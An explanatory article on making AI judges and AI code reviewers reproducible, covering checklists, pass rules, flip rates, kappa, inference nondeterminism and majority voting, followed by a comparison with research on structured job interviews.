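# Making AI judge verdicts reproducible through structured scope and checklists

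## What an AI judge does and what makes its verdict reproducible

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates a piece of work and returns a verdict: pass or fail, a score, or which of two answers is better. Developers use AI judges to rank the outputs of other models, fill public leaderboards and supply scores for training new models, as Yagubyan (2026) notes in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. AI judges became widespread because they are fast and cheap and, on average, agree fairly well with people. But the same judge sometimes returns a different verdict on the same work. An AI reviewer, a judge that also lists the problems it found, often returns a different list. Engineers try to make these judges more consistent by narrowing what they look for, splitting the judgment into yes-or-no questions and fixing the form of the answer. Whether that works depends partly on what counts as a repeatable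 verdict.

### A code change under review

Suppose a programmer at an online shop rewrites the page where customers look up their past orders. An AI reviewer reads the new code before it is merged into the shop's main program. The new code has four problems. It pastes whatever a customer types straight into a database command, so an attacker could type in commands of their own, a flaw called SQL injection. It writes the database password to a log file. It crashes when a customer has no orders. And it reloads the whole order list for every line on the page, which slows the page down.

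The reviewer answers "do not merge" and lists the SQL injection, the crash, and a database connection that it says the code never closes, although the code does close it. "Do not merge" is the verdict, the judge's overall decision. Each item on the list is a finding, one specific problem that a reviewer reports. The report of an open connection is a hallucinated finding, which is a reported problem that does not exist in the work or breaks no stated requirement.

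A program that merges code automatically needs only the verdict, while the programmer who has to fix the page needs the findings. Some review formats record the two separately. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark of proposed additions to libraries of computer-checked mathematics, has one field for the verdict (ready to merge, not ready, or uncertain) and others for the main blockers and the smallest set of changes needed. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models as code reviewers, defines a finding as a record with a file, a range of lines, a type of problem, a severity and a description. A definition like this is necessary because telling whether two runs reported the same problem requires a rule for matching their findings.

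Companies already run reviewers like this on a large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system in which a language model comments on code and accepts or rejects it. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000, and a change that clears every stage can be merged without a person reading it. Meta built it because code was arriving faster than people could review it. Changes per developer per month rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share reviewed within a day fell. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI reviewer reads every proposed change to OpenAI's code.

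The same shortage of human attention motivates research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI work they could not check unaided, often with the help of other AI systems. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the goal as reliable supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after models reach roughly human-level performance. Many of the proposed methods place an AI judge or critic between the person and the work, because people are too few and too slow to read everything and may lack the knowledge for harder tasks. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes an early example, in which models were trained to help people find errors in code. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI developers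 have since automated part of their safety evaluation and oversight with internal models. The report lists the unverified alignment of the overseeing AI systems as a core research gap.

### Scope, checklist and pass rule

The scope of a review is the material an operator gives the reviewer to examine and the kinds of problem the operator asks it to report. For the order page, the operator might provide only the changed lines or the shop's entire program, and might ask for every problem or only security flaws. If the scope is limited to security, leaving out the slow page is not an error. Operators can also keep some work away from the AI reviewer. Meta, for example, excludes open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting law from RADAR.

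A rubric is any written set of criteria for judging a piece of work, and a checklist is a rubric written as separate questions, usually with yes-or-no answers. One for the order page might read:

- Does the change keep customers' typed text separate from database commands?
- Does it keep passwords out of log files?
- Does the page work for a customer with no orders?
- Does the page load the order list only once?

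The answers do not settle the verdict until someone adds a pass rule. "Merge only if every answer is yes" stops any change with one of these flaws, while "Merge if at least three answers are yes" lets through a change whose only flaw is a leaked password. Meta's rule is strict. The reviewer compares each part of a change with a fixed list of safe signals (deleting dead code, reformatting, adding tests) and risk signals (logic errors, exposed passwords, SQL injection). It accepts a change automatically only if every part falls into a safe category, there are no risk signals, and its confidence score is at least 8 out of 10. The model itself probably supplies the confidence score, in which case one part of this otherwise fixed rule is still an open-ended judgment.

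The pass rule helps set a judge's strictness, meaning how readily it fails work. Measuring strictness takes two numbers, how often the judge fails sound work and how often it fails flawed work. A judge that fails 10 of 100 sound changes and 90 of 100 flawed ones mostly separates flawed changes from sound ones. A judge that fails 50 of each rejects the same total, but its verdicts give no information about which changes are flawed.

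Findings need two measures, coverage and precision. Coverage (also called recall) is the share of real problems that a reviewer reports. The reviewer of the order page reported two of four, so its coverage is 50%. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real. Two of the reviewer's three reported problems were real, so its precision is 67%. Neither measure accounts for how much each problem matters, so *Bigger Isn't Always Better* also scores reviewers with weights: 4 for a critical finding, 2 for high severity, 1 for medium and 0.5 for low. If the SQL injection is critical, the leaked password high, the crash medium and the slowness low, the reviewer found 5 of 7.5 points, for a weighted coverage of 67%.

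Coverage and precision pull against each other, because a reviewer that reports every suspicion will catch more real problems and raise more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the two in a formula. If *p* is the chance that a suspicion is right, the value of reporting it is

$$V = pS - K - (1 - p)F$$

where *S* is the cost saved by catching a real bug, *K* the cost of having a person check the report, and *F* the damage from a false alarm. Say a real bug would cost an hour, checking a report takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does twenty minutes' worth of damage to the programmer's work and patience. A suspicion that is 60% likely to be right is then worth reporting (36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes gained), and one that is 20% likely is not (12 − 10 − 16 = 14 minutes lost). OpenAI chose to give up some coverage for precision, on the grounds that engineers stop using a noisy reviewer.

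### Four kinds of reproducibility

The simplest check is to run the same reviewer on the order page again, with the same instructions, and see whether the verdict changes. The rate at which repeated verdicts match is the judge's test-retest agreement. Measurement scientists call this set-up a *repeatability condition of measurement*, which JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology describes as using the same procedure, operators, instrument and location over a short period.

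A language model can fail this check because it normally picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so each verdict is one draw from a distribution of possible verdicts. An operator can reduce the randomness by lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how often it picks less likely words, or can fix the random seed so that the same draw comes up every time. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) object in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* that fixing the seed hides the problem. If 60% of possible runs would reject the order page, a fixed seed might still return "merge" every time, and nobody would learn how divided the possible verdicts were.

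Yagubyan compares the same two answers repeatedly and reports a flip rate, the share of runs that depart from the majority verdict. The two judges he tested averaged 13.6%. The flip rate can understate how often two runs disagree. A judge that picks the same answer in 80% of runs has a flip rate of 20%, but two new runs will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

A verdict may also depend on how the operator words the request. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", each followed by a request for a yes or a no. Counting disagreements between the two wordings would exaggerate the effect, since a judge also disagrees with itself under identical wording. They therefore put each item to the judge four times, twice in each wording, and subtracted the judge's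 agreement across wordings from its agreement under identical wording. If a judge matches itself on 96% of items under one wording and on 90% across two, rewording lowers agreement by six points. A very noisy judge can look insensitive to wording because its agreement is already low, so they draw no conclusions where agreement under identical wording is below 90%.

Two models may also disagree about the order page. Inter-judge agreement is how often different judges return the same verdict on the same input. It is close to what JCGM means by "reproducibility", which allows for different operators, locations and measuring systems. Agreement can be low even when each judge is consistent, because one model may always treat a slow page as grounds for rejection while another never does.

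Finally, two runs can reach the same verdict but list different problems. Suppose a second run on the order page also ends in "do not merge" but lists the leaked password and the slow page. The verdict was reproduced, but a programmer who fixed only what the first run listed would still leave the password in the log.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a study by a company that sells a code scanner, measured repeatability by running identical security scans five times with several models. Of the flaws the models found that the company's scanner also reports, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of the models' additional findings, only 14% appeared in all five runs, and half appeared in just one. An additional finding may be a false alarm or a real flaw that the scanner missed, so these numbers measure repeatability but don't show which tool was right.

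*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical searches of the image-processing library Pillow. Each run judged the same 8,115 candidate flaws and reported between 125 and 147 of them. Although the totals were similar, the findings varied between runs. A second run would be expected to add 32 findings that the first had not reported, roughly a quarter of its list. Of the findings that rested on several separate judgments within a run, 73% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 16% of those that rested on one.

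### Reliability and validity

All four kinds of reproducibility are forms of reliability, or consistency. Validity is how well a verdict measures what its users want measured. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong.

For code review, the extreme case is a judge that passes everything. Its verdict is the same every day and under any wording of the request, and it agrees with every other judge that passes everything. Its list of findings never changes because it is always empty. But its coverage is zero, so it would also pass the order page with the password in the log.

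Judges in real use can show a milder form of the same fault. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers and showed each pair in both orders, so a judge with no position preference would choose the first answer half the time. Two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 on test-retest reliability, where 1 is perfect. Yet Qwen chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, and Gemini about 62%. It seems better to class this bias as a failure of validity, because repetition cannot reveal it, although Yagubyan counts it as one layer of a judge's reliability. Random errors tend to cancel when an operator runs a judge many times and takes the majority verdict, but a bias remains however many times the judge runs, and two judges that share it will agree with each other.

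Reliability is still necessary, since a judge that gives random verdicts measures nothing about the code. But evidence of validity has to come from outside the judge, such as from changes with known flaws or from what happens after merging. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR-reviewed changes were later undone a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. These are good results for the system as a whole, but they are weaker evidence about the language model inside it, because RADAR picks out low-risk changes before the model reads them.

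### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement overstates how reproducible a judge's verdicts are when the judge gives most work the same verdict. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 code changes on Monday and the same 100 on Tuesday, and passes 80 each day.

| | Tuesday: pass | Tuesday: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: pass | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Monday: fail | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

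The two runs agree on 80 changes, which sounds respectable. But of the 20 changes that failed on Monday, only half failed again on Tuesday. Kappa, a measure that the statistician Jacob Cohen published in 1960, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

*p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.80, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each run assigned its 80 passes and 20 fails at random. Both runs would then pass a change with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so *p*ₑ is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, which means the reviewer achieved a little over a third of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

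Kappa depends on the mix of verdicts as well as on the judge. If each run had passed 50 changes and failed 50, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. This makes it hard to compare kappas from two sets of work with different shares of flawed items.

Correcting for chance agreement can lower a judge's score considerably. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, Norman and colleagues found that a judge with 85% agreement with people has a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably does not account for the whole drop, since 85% agreement on two evenly used labels would give a kappa of 0.70. Their agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

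When nearly every verdict is the same, kappa can be close to zero even if raters almost always agree. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a study of a form for psychiatric care, eight raters each answered the same questions about 20 extracts from medical records. On one question they agreed 97% of the time but kappa was 0.027, because the answers were so lopsided that chance would produce almost as much agreement. On five other questions, every rater gave the same answer for every extract, so kappa could not be calculated.

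Kappa is also undefined for two runs of a judge that passes everything, because observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones does reveal the problem. If 80 of the 100 changes are sound, the judge is right 80% of the time, but chance agreement is also 80%, so kappa is zero.

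## How often an unchanged AI judge changes its verdict

An AI reviewer can pass the order page on Monday and fail it on Tuesday even though nobody has changed the code, the instructions or the name of the model. The model picks its words partly at random, the server's arithmetic varies slightly with how busy it is, and the company hosting the model may update it without telling anyone. An operator can turn off the random word choice, but the other two causes remain.

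### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature. Suppose a judge is choosing between "fail" and "pass" for its verdict, and "fail" scores 0.4 higher. At a temperature of 1, the judge writes "fail" 60% of the time. This rises to 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

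Random choices earlier in the answer can also affect the verdict, because many judges write out their reasoning first and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The same judge may answer "fail" if its reasoning happens to begin with the SQL injection and "pass" if it begins with the page's tidy layout.

This also means that temperature zero may not return the judge's most common verdict. Suppose the judge's response can open with one of three words, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The first always leads to "fail" and the other two always lead to "pass". The judge then passes the page in 60% of ordinary runs, but at temperature zero it always starts with the first word and so fails the page.

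### Arithmetic that depends on server load

A judge often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, which in theory should make its answers identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a total can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

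Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result each time. It rejects the explanation engineers often give for why a language model's output varies, which is that chips do many sums in parallel and might combine them in whatever order they finish.

The number of requests the server handles at once varies. The server groups requests from different users into a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server splits up long sums. A different split changes the order in which numbers are added, so the scores for the order page shift very slightly with the number of other requests in its batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same problem in SGLang, another program for running language models.

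Such a small shift changes the output only when two tokens have almost equal scores. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A judge that writes a page of reasoning before its verdict has hundreds of chances to hit a near tie like this, compared with one for a judge that answers with a single word.

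The company then rewrote the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the rewritten routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 answers.

### Changes behind a fixed model name

A model's name may not refer to a fixed model, because providers later redirect or retire some names. A name that includes a date usually refers to fixed weights, the numbers the model learned in training, but the provider can still change the software and hardware that run them. Norman and colleagues describe their results on 21 judges as a snapshot of five weeks in spring 2026, because providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it.

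Users can't easily tell when this has happened. Some providers attach a "fingerprint" to each answer, a code meant to identify the system that produced it. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) checked four providers and found that two supplied no fingerprint. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 values over one day's tests, but answers with matching fingerprints agreed no more often (85%) than answers with different ones (88%). DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, yet repeated answers matched only 88% of the time. A constant fingerprint is therefore poor evidence that a judge will repeat its verdict, and users can't reliably infer an update from a changed verdict.

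### What repeated runs show

Yagubyan found an average flip rate of 13.6%, but the rate varied widely between questions. He gave two OpenAI models 29 pairs of answers and asked 50 times which answer in each pair was better. For half the questions, the flip rate was no more than 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. But for each judge, eight questions had flip rates above 20%. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini departed from its most common verdict in 56% of runs, which was possible because it could also declare a tie. The three coding questions were among the least stable, with average flip rates of 39% for one judge and 22% for the other. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose pairs whose answers were similar in quality.

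Setting the temperature to zero cut the average flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers. However, his main experiment varied which answer came first from run to run, and if the temperature-zero runs did too, some of those flips may reflect a preference for the first or second position. The same preference would make a judge look more consistent in an experiment that kept the order fixed.

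Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also give inconsistent verdicts. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three of them three times each with unchanged prompts and settings. It measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, but can compare more than two sets of verdicts. For judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, the values fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. All six values are below 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons.

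Scores seem to vary more when the criterion is vaguer. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models score answers from a company's chatbot ten times, rating relevance, accuracy and completeness from 0 to 1. Completeness scores varied most. In one answer, the chatbot said it could not supply a diagram. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the answer fully complete, while a GPT-4 model gave it half marks because it didn't suggest an alternative.

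Setting the temperature to zero nearly eliminated the variation in Gemini's scores and reduced it for the two GPT models, but it made little difference for the two Claude models. The models sometimes broke the required layout, which caused the software to record a wrong score, so some of the measured variation may not reflect changes in judgment. The dataset is also small and private, so the ranking of models deserves less weight than the general pattern.

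The strictest of these tests was part of a study by Zhu and Zhang on whether a judge could tell from part of a solution whether the final answer would be correct. The judge ranked ten solutions to each of a set of arithmetic problems. At least 24 hours after sending 100 of these ranking requests, Zhu and Zhang sent exactly the same requests again. They had preregistered the study, fixing their methods and pass marks in advance, and required 99% of the rankings to match. Only 78 of the 100 did, so they stopped the project.

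The judge looks much more stable by other measures of the same data. Its top choice was the same in 95 of the 100 cases, and 98.6% of the pairwise comparisons within the rankings were unchanged. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by one swap between neighbours. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the data could have called this judge nearly stable. The right measure depends on how the ranking will be used. A developer who needs only the best solution can ignore a swap between eighth and ninth place.

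To test whether an overnight update explained the changes, Zhu and Zhang sent the 100 requests five times on each of two days. Typical agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. A repeat over five more days gave almost the same result, so updates are unlikely to be the main cause. Typical same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88% across four providers, so the problem was not limited to one company.

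They also tested a judge on their own server, using routines designed to give the same result for any batch size. Excluding malformed answers, agreement was 98.7% when the server was quiet and 89% when it was handling eight other streams of requests, whereas Thinking Machines achieved perfect repetition. The result comes from a single model and set-up, and the cause of the remaining variation is unknown, but it suggests that operators should test their own judges under realistic load.

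Norman and colleagues report much steadier judges than *Rating Roulette* does. They ran 16 models at temperature zero and turned off caching so the software couldn't return a stored answer instead of judging again. Average test-retest reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. The difference probably reflects both the temperature setting and the choice of models. Across all these experiments, verdicts on clear cases seldom change, and most changes occur in close ones.

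### How majority voting reduces random changes

An operator can reduce random changes by running a judge several times and taking the most common verdict. If there are two possible verdicts and each run independently gives the usual one with probability *q*, the chance that a majority of three runs gives it is

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$$

The first term covers three matching runs, and the second covers the three ways of getting two out of three. For *q* = 0.8 the result is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so three runs cut the chance of an unusual verdict from 20% to about 10%. The same calculation for larger numbers of runs gives:

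| Chance that one run gives the usual verdict | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% | 78.7% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps least when the judge is most divided. If the judge gives its usual verdict in 60% of runs, it would take about 65 runs for the majority to match that verdict 95% of the time.

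This explains why real judges need more runs than their average flip rate implies. If every question had a flip rate of 13.6%, a majority of three runs would return the usual verdict about 95% of the time. When Yagubyan drew random samples from his 50 runs, the majority of three matched the 50-run majority only 90% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. Voting was hardly needed on the steady questions and helped little on the divided ones. Yagubyan recommends 15 runs for high-variance questions in his abstract, but in his detailed results, 15 runs reach only 90% on those questions, and even 50 are not enough for 95%.

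Eleven runs also cost eleven times as much as one. Reviewing each of the 535,000 code changes that Meta's RADAR has reviewed eleven times would take almost 5.9 million reviews. Yagubyan suggests a cheaper scheme that starts with 5 to 10 runs and adds more, up to 50, only where the verdicts are split.

Voting can also make verdicts slightly more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared three ways of using each judge on the summary task. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries and the share of unfaithful ones that the judge classified correctly.

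| Judge | One run, on average | Majority of three | Random choice off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

They conclude that switching off random word choice makes judges less accurate. The evidence is weak, since none of the drops in accuracy is larger than the normal variation between runs. The gains from voting are more convincing, at least for DeepSeek and Qwen 3, whose majority verdicts beat their best single run.

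Collecting more votes cannot settle a true tie. In an earlier part of their project, Zhu and Zhang asked a judge how likely each of four solutions was to be correct. The probabilities typically moved by less than one percentage point between runs, but the rankings based on them were unstable. In a typical set, the two closest solutions were less than a billionth apart, and about a third of the sets contained exact ties. They then simulated taking up to 500 samples for each judgment, which would have required 748,000 requests. The rankings failed their stability test in all 500 simulations. In cases like these, letting the judge answer "tie" or "uncertain" seems more sensible than collecting more votes.

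### Why a steady judge can still be wrong

Majority voting makes a judge's usual verdict more likely, whether or not that verdict is right. Suppose a reviewer should fail the order page because of the password in the log, but does so in only 40% of runs. A majority of three will fail the page 35% of the time, and a majority of eleven only 25% of the time. If the reviewer never detects the problem, it will pass the page no matter how many times it runs.

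Overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose a judge is right in 80% of runs on each of 80 code changes, and in 40% of runs on each of 20 others. A single run is right 72% of the time on average, and the majority verdict of eleven runs is right 84% of the time. With many more runs, accuracy falls back towards 80%, because the majority verdict becomes almost certain to be right on the 80 changes and wrong on the 20. Yagubyan's target of 95% has the same limitation, because it measures agreement with the judge's own 50-run majority rather than with a correct answer.

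The position bias that Norman and colleagues found is an error of this kind. Qwen 3 8B, which strongly favoured answers in one position, had the highest test-retest reliability of the 16 judges, 0.992. On JudgeBench, its agreement with the correct answers (kappa) was 0.29, the third lowest of 21. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, was both consistent and accurate on JudgeBench, with a reliability of 0.978 and a kappa of 0.84.

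On MT-Bench, each of the 21 judges had a kappa 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement with people. Judges that did well on one benchmark did not always do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

A comparison with human ratings shows the difference between consistency and accuracy more directly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 answers from a small language model on a scale from 0 to 100. Two locally run AI judges scored each answer three times, using a shared rubric.

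| Judge | Same score in all three runs | Correlation with human scores | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points too high |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points too high |

LLaMA was the more consistent judge but agreed less with people. On mathematics questions, the correlation between its scores and the human average was just 0.026, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain this, because their scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. The two judges also agreed more with each other (0.531) than either did with the people, which suggests that they shared some errors. Both models are small and old, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate today's best judges are.

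Lau argues that even a judge that is always wrong has some value because users can learn to ignore it, whereas they cannot tell which of an erratic judge's verdicts to trust. But users can know to ignore it only if someone has already compared its verdicts with correct answers, since consistency alone does not show whether a judge is right or wrong.

The same problem limits the use of agreement as a measure of confidence. An operator might run a reviewer five times, accept unanimous verdicts automatically and send split ones to a person. The split verdicts are worth sending because another run could easily change the outcome. But the unanimous ones will include every flaw that the reviewer always misses. A more consistent reviewer sends fewer cases to a person, even if it makes just as many mistakes. An operator can estimate how many flaws get through by having people check a random sample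 of the unanimous verdicts.

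## What structure did for agreement between job interviewers

Two managers who interview the same job candidate often disagree, much as two runs of an AI judge can. Psychologists have long studied this problem, and the first comprehensive review of their research appeared in 1949. The main remedy they found is structure, which means deciding in advance what interviewers will ask and how they will score the answers.

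### The parts of a structured interview

Suppose the online shop wants to hire someone to handle customer complaints. In an unstructured interview, a manager asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. In a structured interview, the shop replaces some of the manager's choices with rules. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) counted how often such rules appeared in 104 interviews described in research from 1997 to 2010.

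| Part of structure | Example at the shop | Share of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions for everyone | Each candidate describes a dispute with a customer | 74% |
| Separate ratings | The manager scores each answer before asking the next question | 71% |
| Anchored rating scale | 1 means "blamed the customer", 5 means "solved the problem and stopped it recurring" | 66% |
| Combination by formula | A spreadsheet averages the ratings | 11% |

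An AI judge's instructions have parts similar to those of a structured interview. The interview's fixed questions resemble the judge's scope, the anchored scale is a rubric, the separate ratings resemble checklist answers, and the formula serves as a pass rule.

Levashina and colleagues used a longer list of 15 parts, which also includes training interviewers, limiting follow-up questions and forbidding interviewers to discuss candidates between interviews. The average interview had about six of the 15. Two "structured" interviews may therefore share few parts, so it is hard to tell from comparing structured and unstructured interviews which part made the difference.

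### Which parts raised agreement

Researchers usually measure agreement as the correlation between two interviewers' scores for the same candidates, which they call interrater reliability. This correlation doesn't reflect differences in strictness. If one interviewer scores every candidate one point lower than the other, the correlation is 1, even though they would pass different candidates if the pass mark were 4.

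Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995) pooled 111 of these correlations in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Agreement depended on interviewer training, study design, and how far the employer had standardized the questions, the scoring of answers and the combination of ratings.

Standardizing the questions improved agreement more when interviewers met the candidate separately than when they sat on a panel, probably because panel members hear the same questions and answers anyway. Interviewers who meet a candidate separately may learn different things, and a fixed list of questions reduces that difference.

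Conway and colleagues found that giving several ratings instead of one helped interviewers agree when a formula combined the ratings, but found no evidence of a benefit when interviewers combined them in their heads. Suppose two managers both give a candidate 5 for patience, 4 for product knowledge and 2 for writing. A formula that averages the ratings gives 3.7 for both managers. But if each manager chooses an overall score, one who thinks writing is essential might give a 2, and one who cares most about patience might give a 4.

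Averaging also cancels some of the random error in the separate ratings. If the errors in three ratings are independent and equally large, the typical error in their average is 58% (1/√3) of the typical error in one rating. An interviewer who instead forms an overall impression from the three ratings may lose this advantage.

A formula also gave better results in Huffcutt's *An empirical investigation of the relationship between multidimensional degree of structure* (1992), a dissertation on how well interviews predict performance. Yet a formula is the rarest of the four parts in the table. Even among interviews in real workplaces, Levashina and colleagues found one in only 19%.

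### What agreement within a panel leaves out

*Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2013) updated the evidence using 125 correlations and a total sample of 32,428. Average reliability was 0.74 when interviewers sat on the same panel and 0.44 when they interviewed the candidate separately.

Separate interviews and panel interviews capture different errors. *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2013) describes three types. A candidate may happen to forget her best example (random response error), she may have slept badly and do worse all day (transient error), and two managers may score the same answer differently (conspect error). If the managers interview her separately on different days, all three errors can reduce their agreement. On a panel, only conspect error does, because both managers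 hear the same answers and her bad day lowers both scores.

If the two groups of studies were otherwise alike, the gap between 0.74 and 0.44 would mean that about 30% of the variation in panel scores came from the particular occasion rather than from lasting differences between candidates. This estimate is rough because the studies covered different jobs and panel members may influence each other.

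Some early research overlooked this distinction. A 1964 review judged agreement between interviewers satisfactory, but McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (*The Validity of Employment Interviews*, 1994) point out that the review's figures came from raters in the same interview.

Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch also found that highly structured interviews were less reliable than they had expected when different interviewers held separate interviews. They leave the cause to future research. One possible cause is that structure controls the interviewer much better than it controls the candidate. Huffcutt and Murphy (2023) note in *Structured interviews* that a question about past experience requires a candidate to search her memory, compare several events, choose one, recall its details and turn them into a story, usually within moments. She could easily choose a different event the next day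 and earn a different score on the same scale.

### How unreliability limits prediction

Employers care about agreement mainly because they want to predict how well a candidate will do the job. In this research, an interview's validity is the correlation between its scores and later job performance, which researchers usually measure by supervisors' ratings. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation, as the attenuation formula shows:

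$$r_{xy} = \rho\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

Here *r*ₓᵧ is the observed correlation between interview scores and job ratings, *ρ* is what that correlation would be if both measures were free of random error, *r*ₓₓ is the reliability of the interview and *r*ᵧᵧ is the reliability of the job ratings. Since *ρ* cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the job ratings were perfectly reliable, this limit would be the square root of the interview's reliability.

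| Interview reliability | Cap with a perfect measure of performance | Cap with job ratings of reliability 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

The cap of 0.86 is too high for a panel interview. An employer wants to know how the candidate will perform over months or years, so a bad day at the interview is a source of error, and the panel's reliability figure of 0.74 doesn't account for it. Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch warn employers not to judge an interview by a reliability figure that leaves out any of the three errors.

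Conway and colleagues estimated upper limits on validity of 0.67 for highly structured interviews and 0.34 for unstructured ones. An interview's actual validity may be far below its limit, because interviewers can agree on scores that have little to do with the job.

### Whether structured interviews predict performance better

Structured interviews could predict better because they contain less random error. Schmidt and Zimmerman (2004) tested whether this was the whole explanation in *A counterintuitive hypothesis about employment interview validity and some supporting evidence*. They used the attenuation formula in reverse to remove the effect of random error from the interview scores, then compared the two kinds of interview. The advantage of structured interviews disappeared in one of four data sets, as it should if random error were the whole explanation. Structured interviews still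 predicted better in another, and unstructured interviews predicted better in the other two.

They also found that the average of three or four independent unstructured interviews predicted job performance as well as one structured interview. A standard formula shows why averaging helps. If one interview has reliability *r*, the average of *k* separate interviews has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

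When a single interview has a reliability of *r* = 0.44, combining four interviews raises reliability to 0.76 and the cap on validity from 0.66 to 0.87. An employer can therefore increase reliability either by adding structure or by using more of interviewers' time.

Estimates of how much structure improves prediction vary widely, even though some of them use the same studies:

| Analysis | Structured | Unstructured |
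|---|---|---|
| McDaniel and colleagues (1994) | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Oh and colleagues (2013) | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Sackett and colleagues (2022) | 0.42 | 0.19 |

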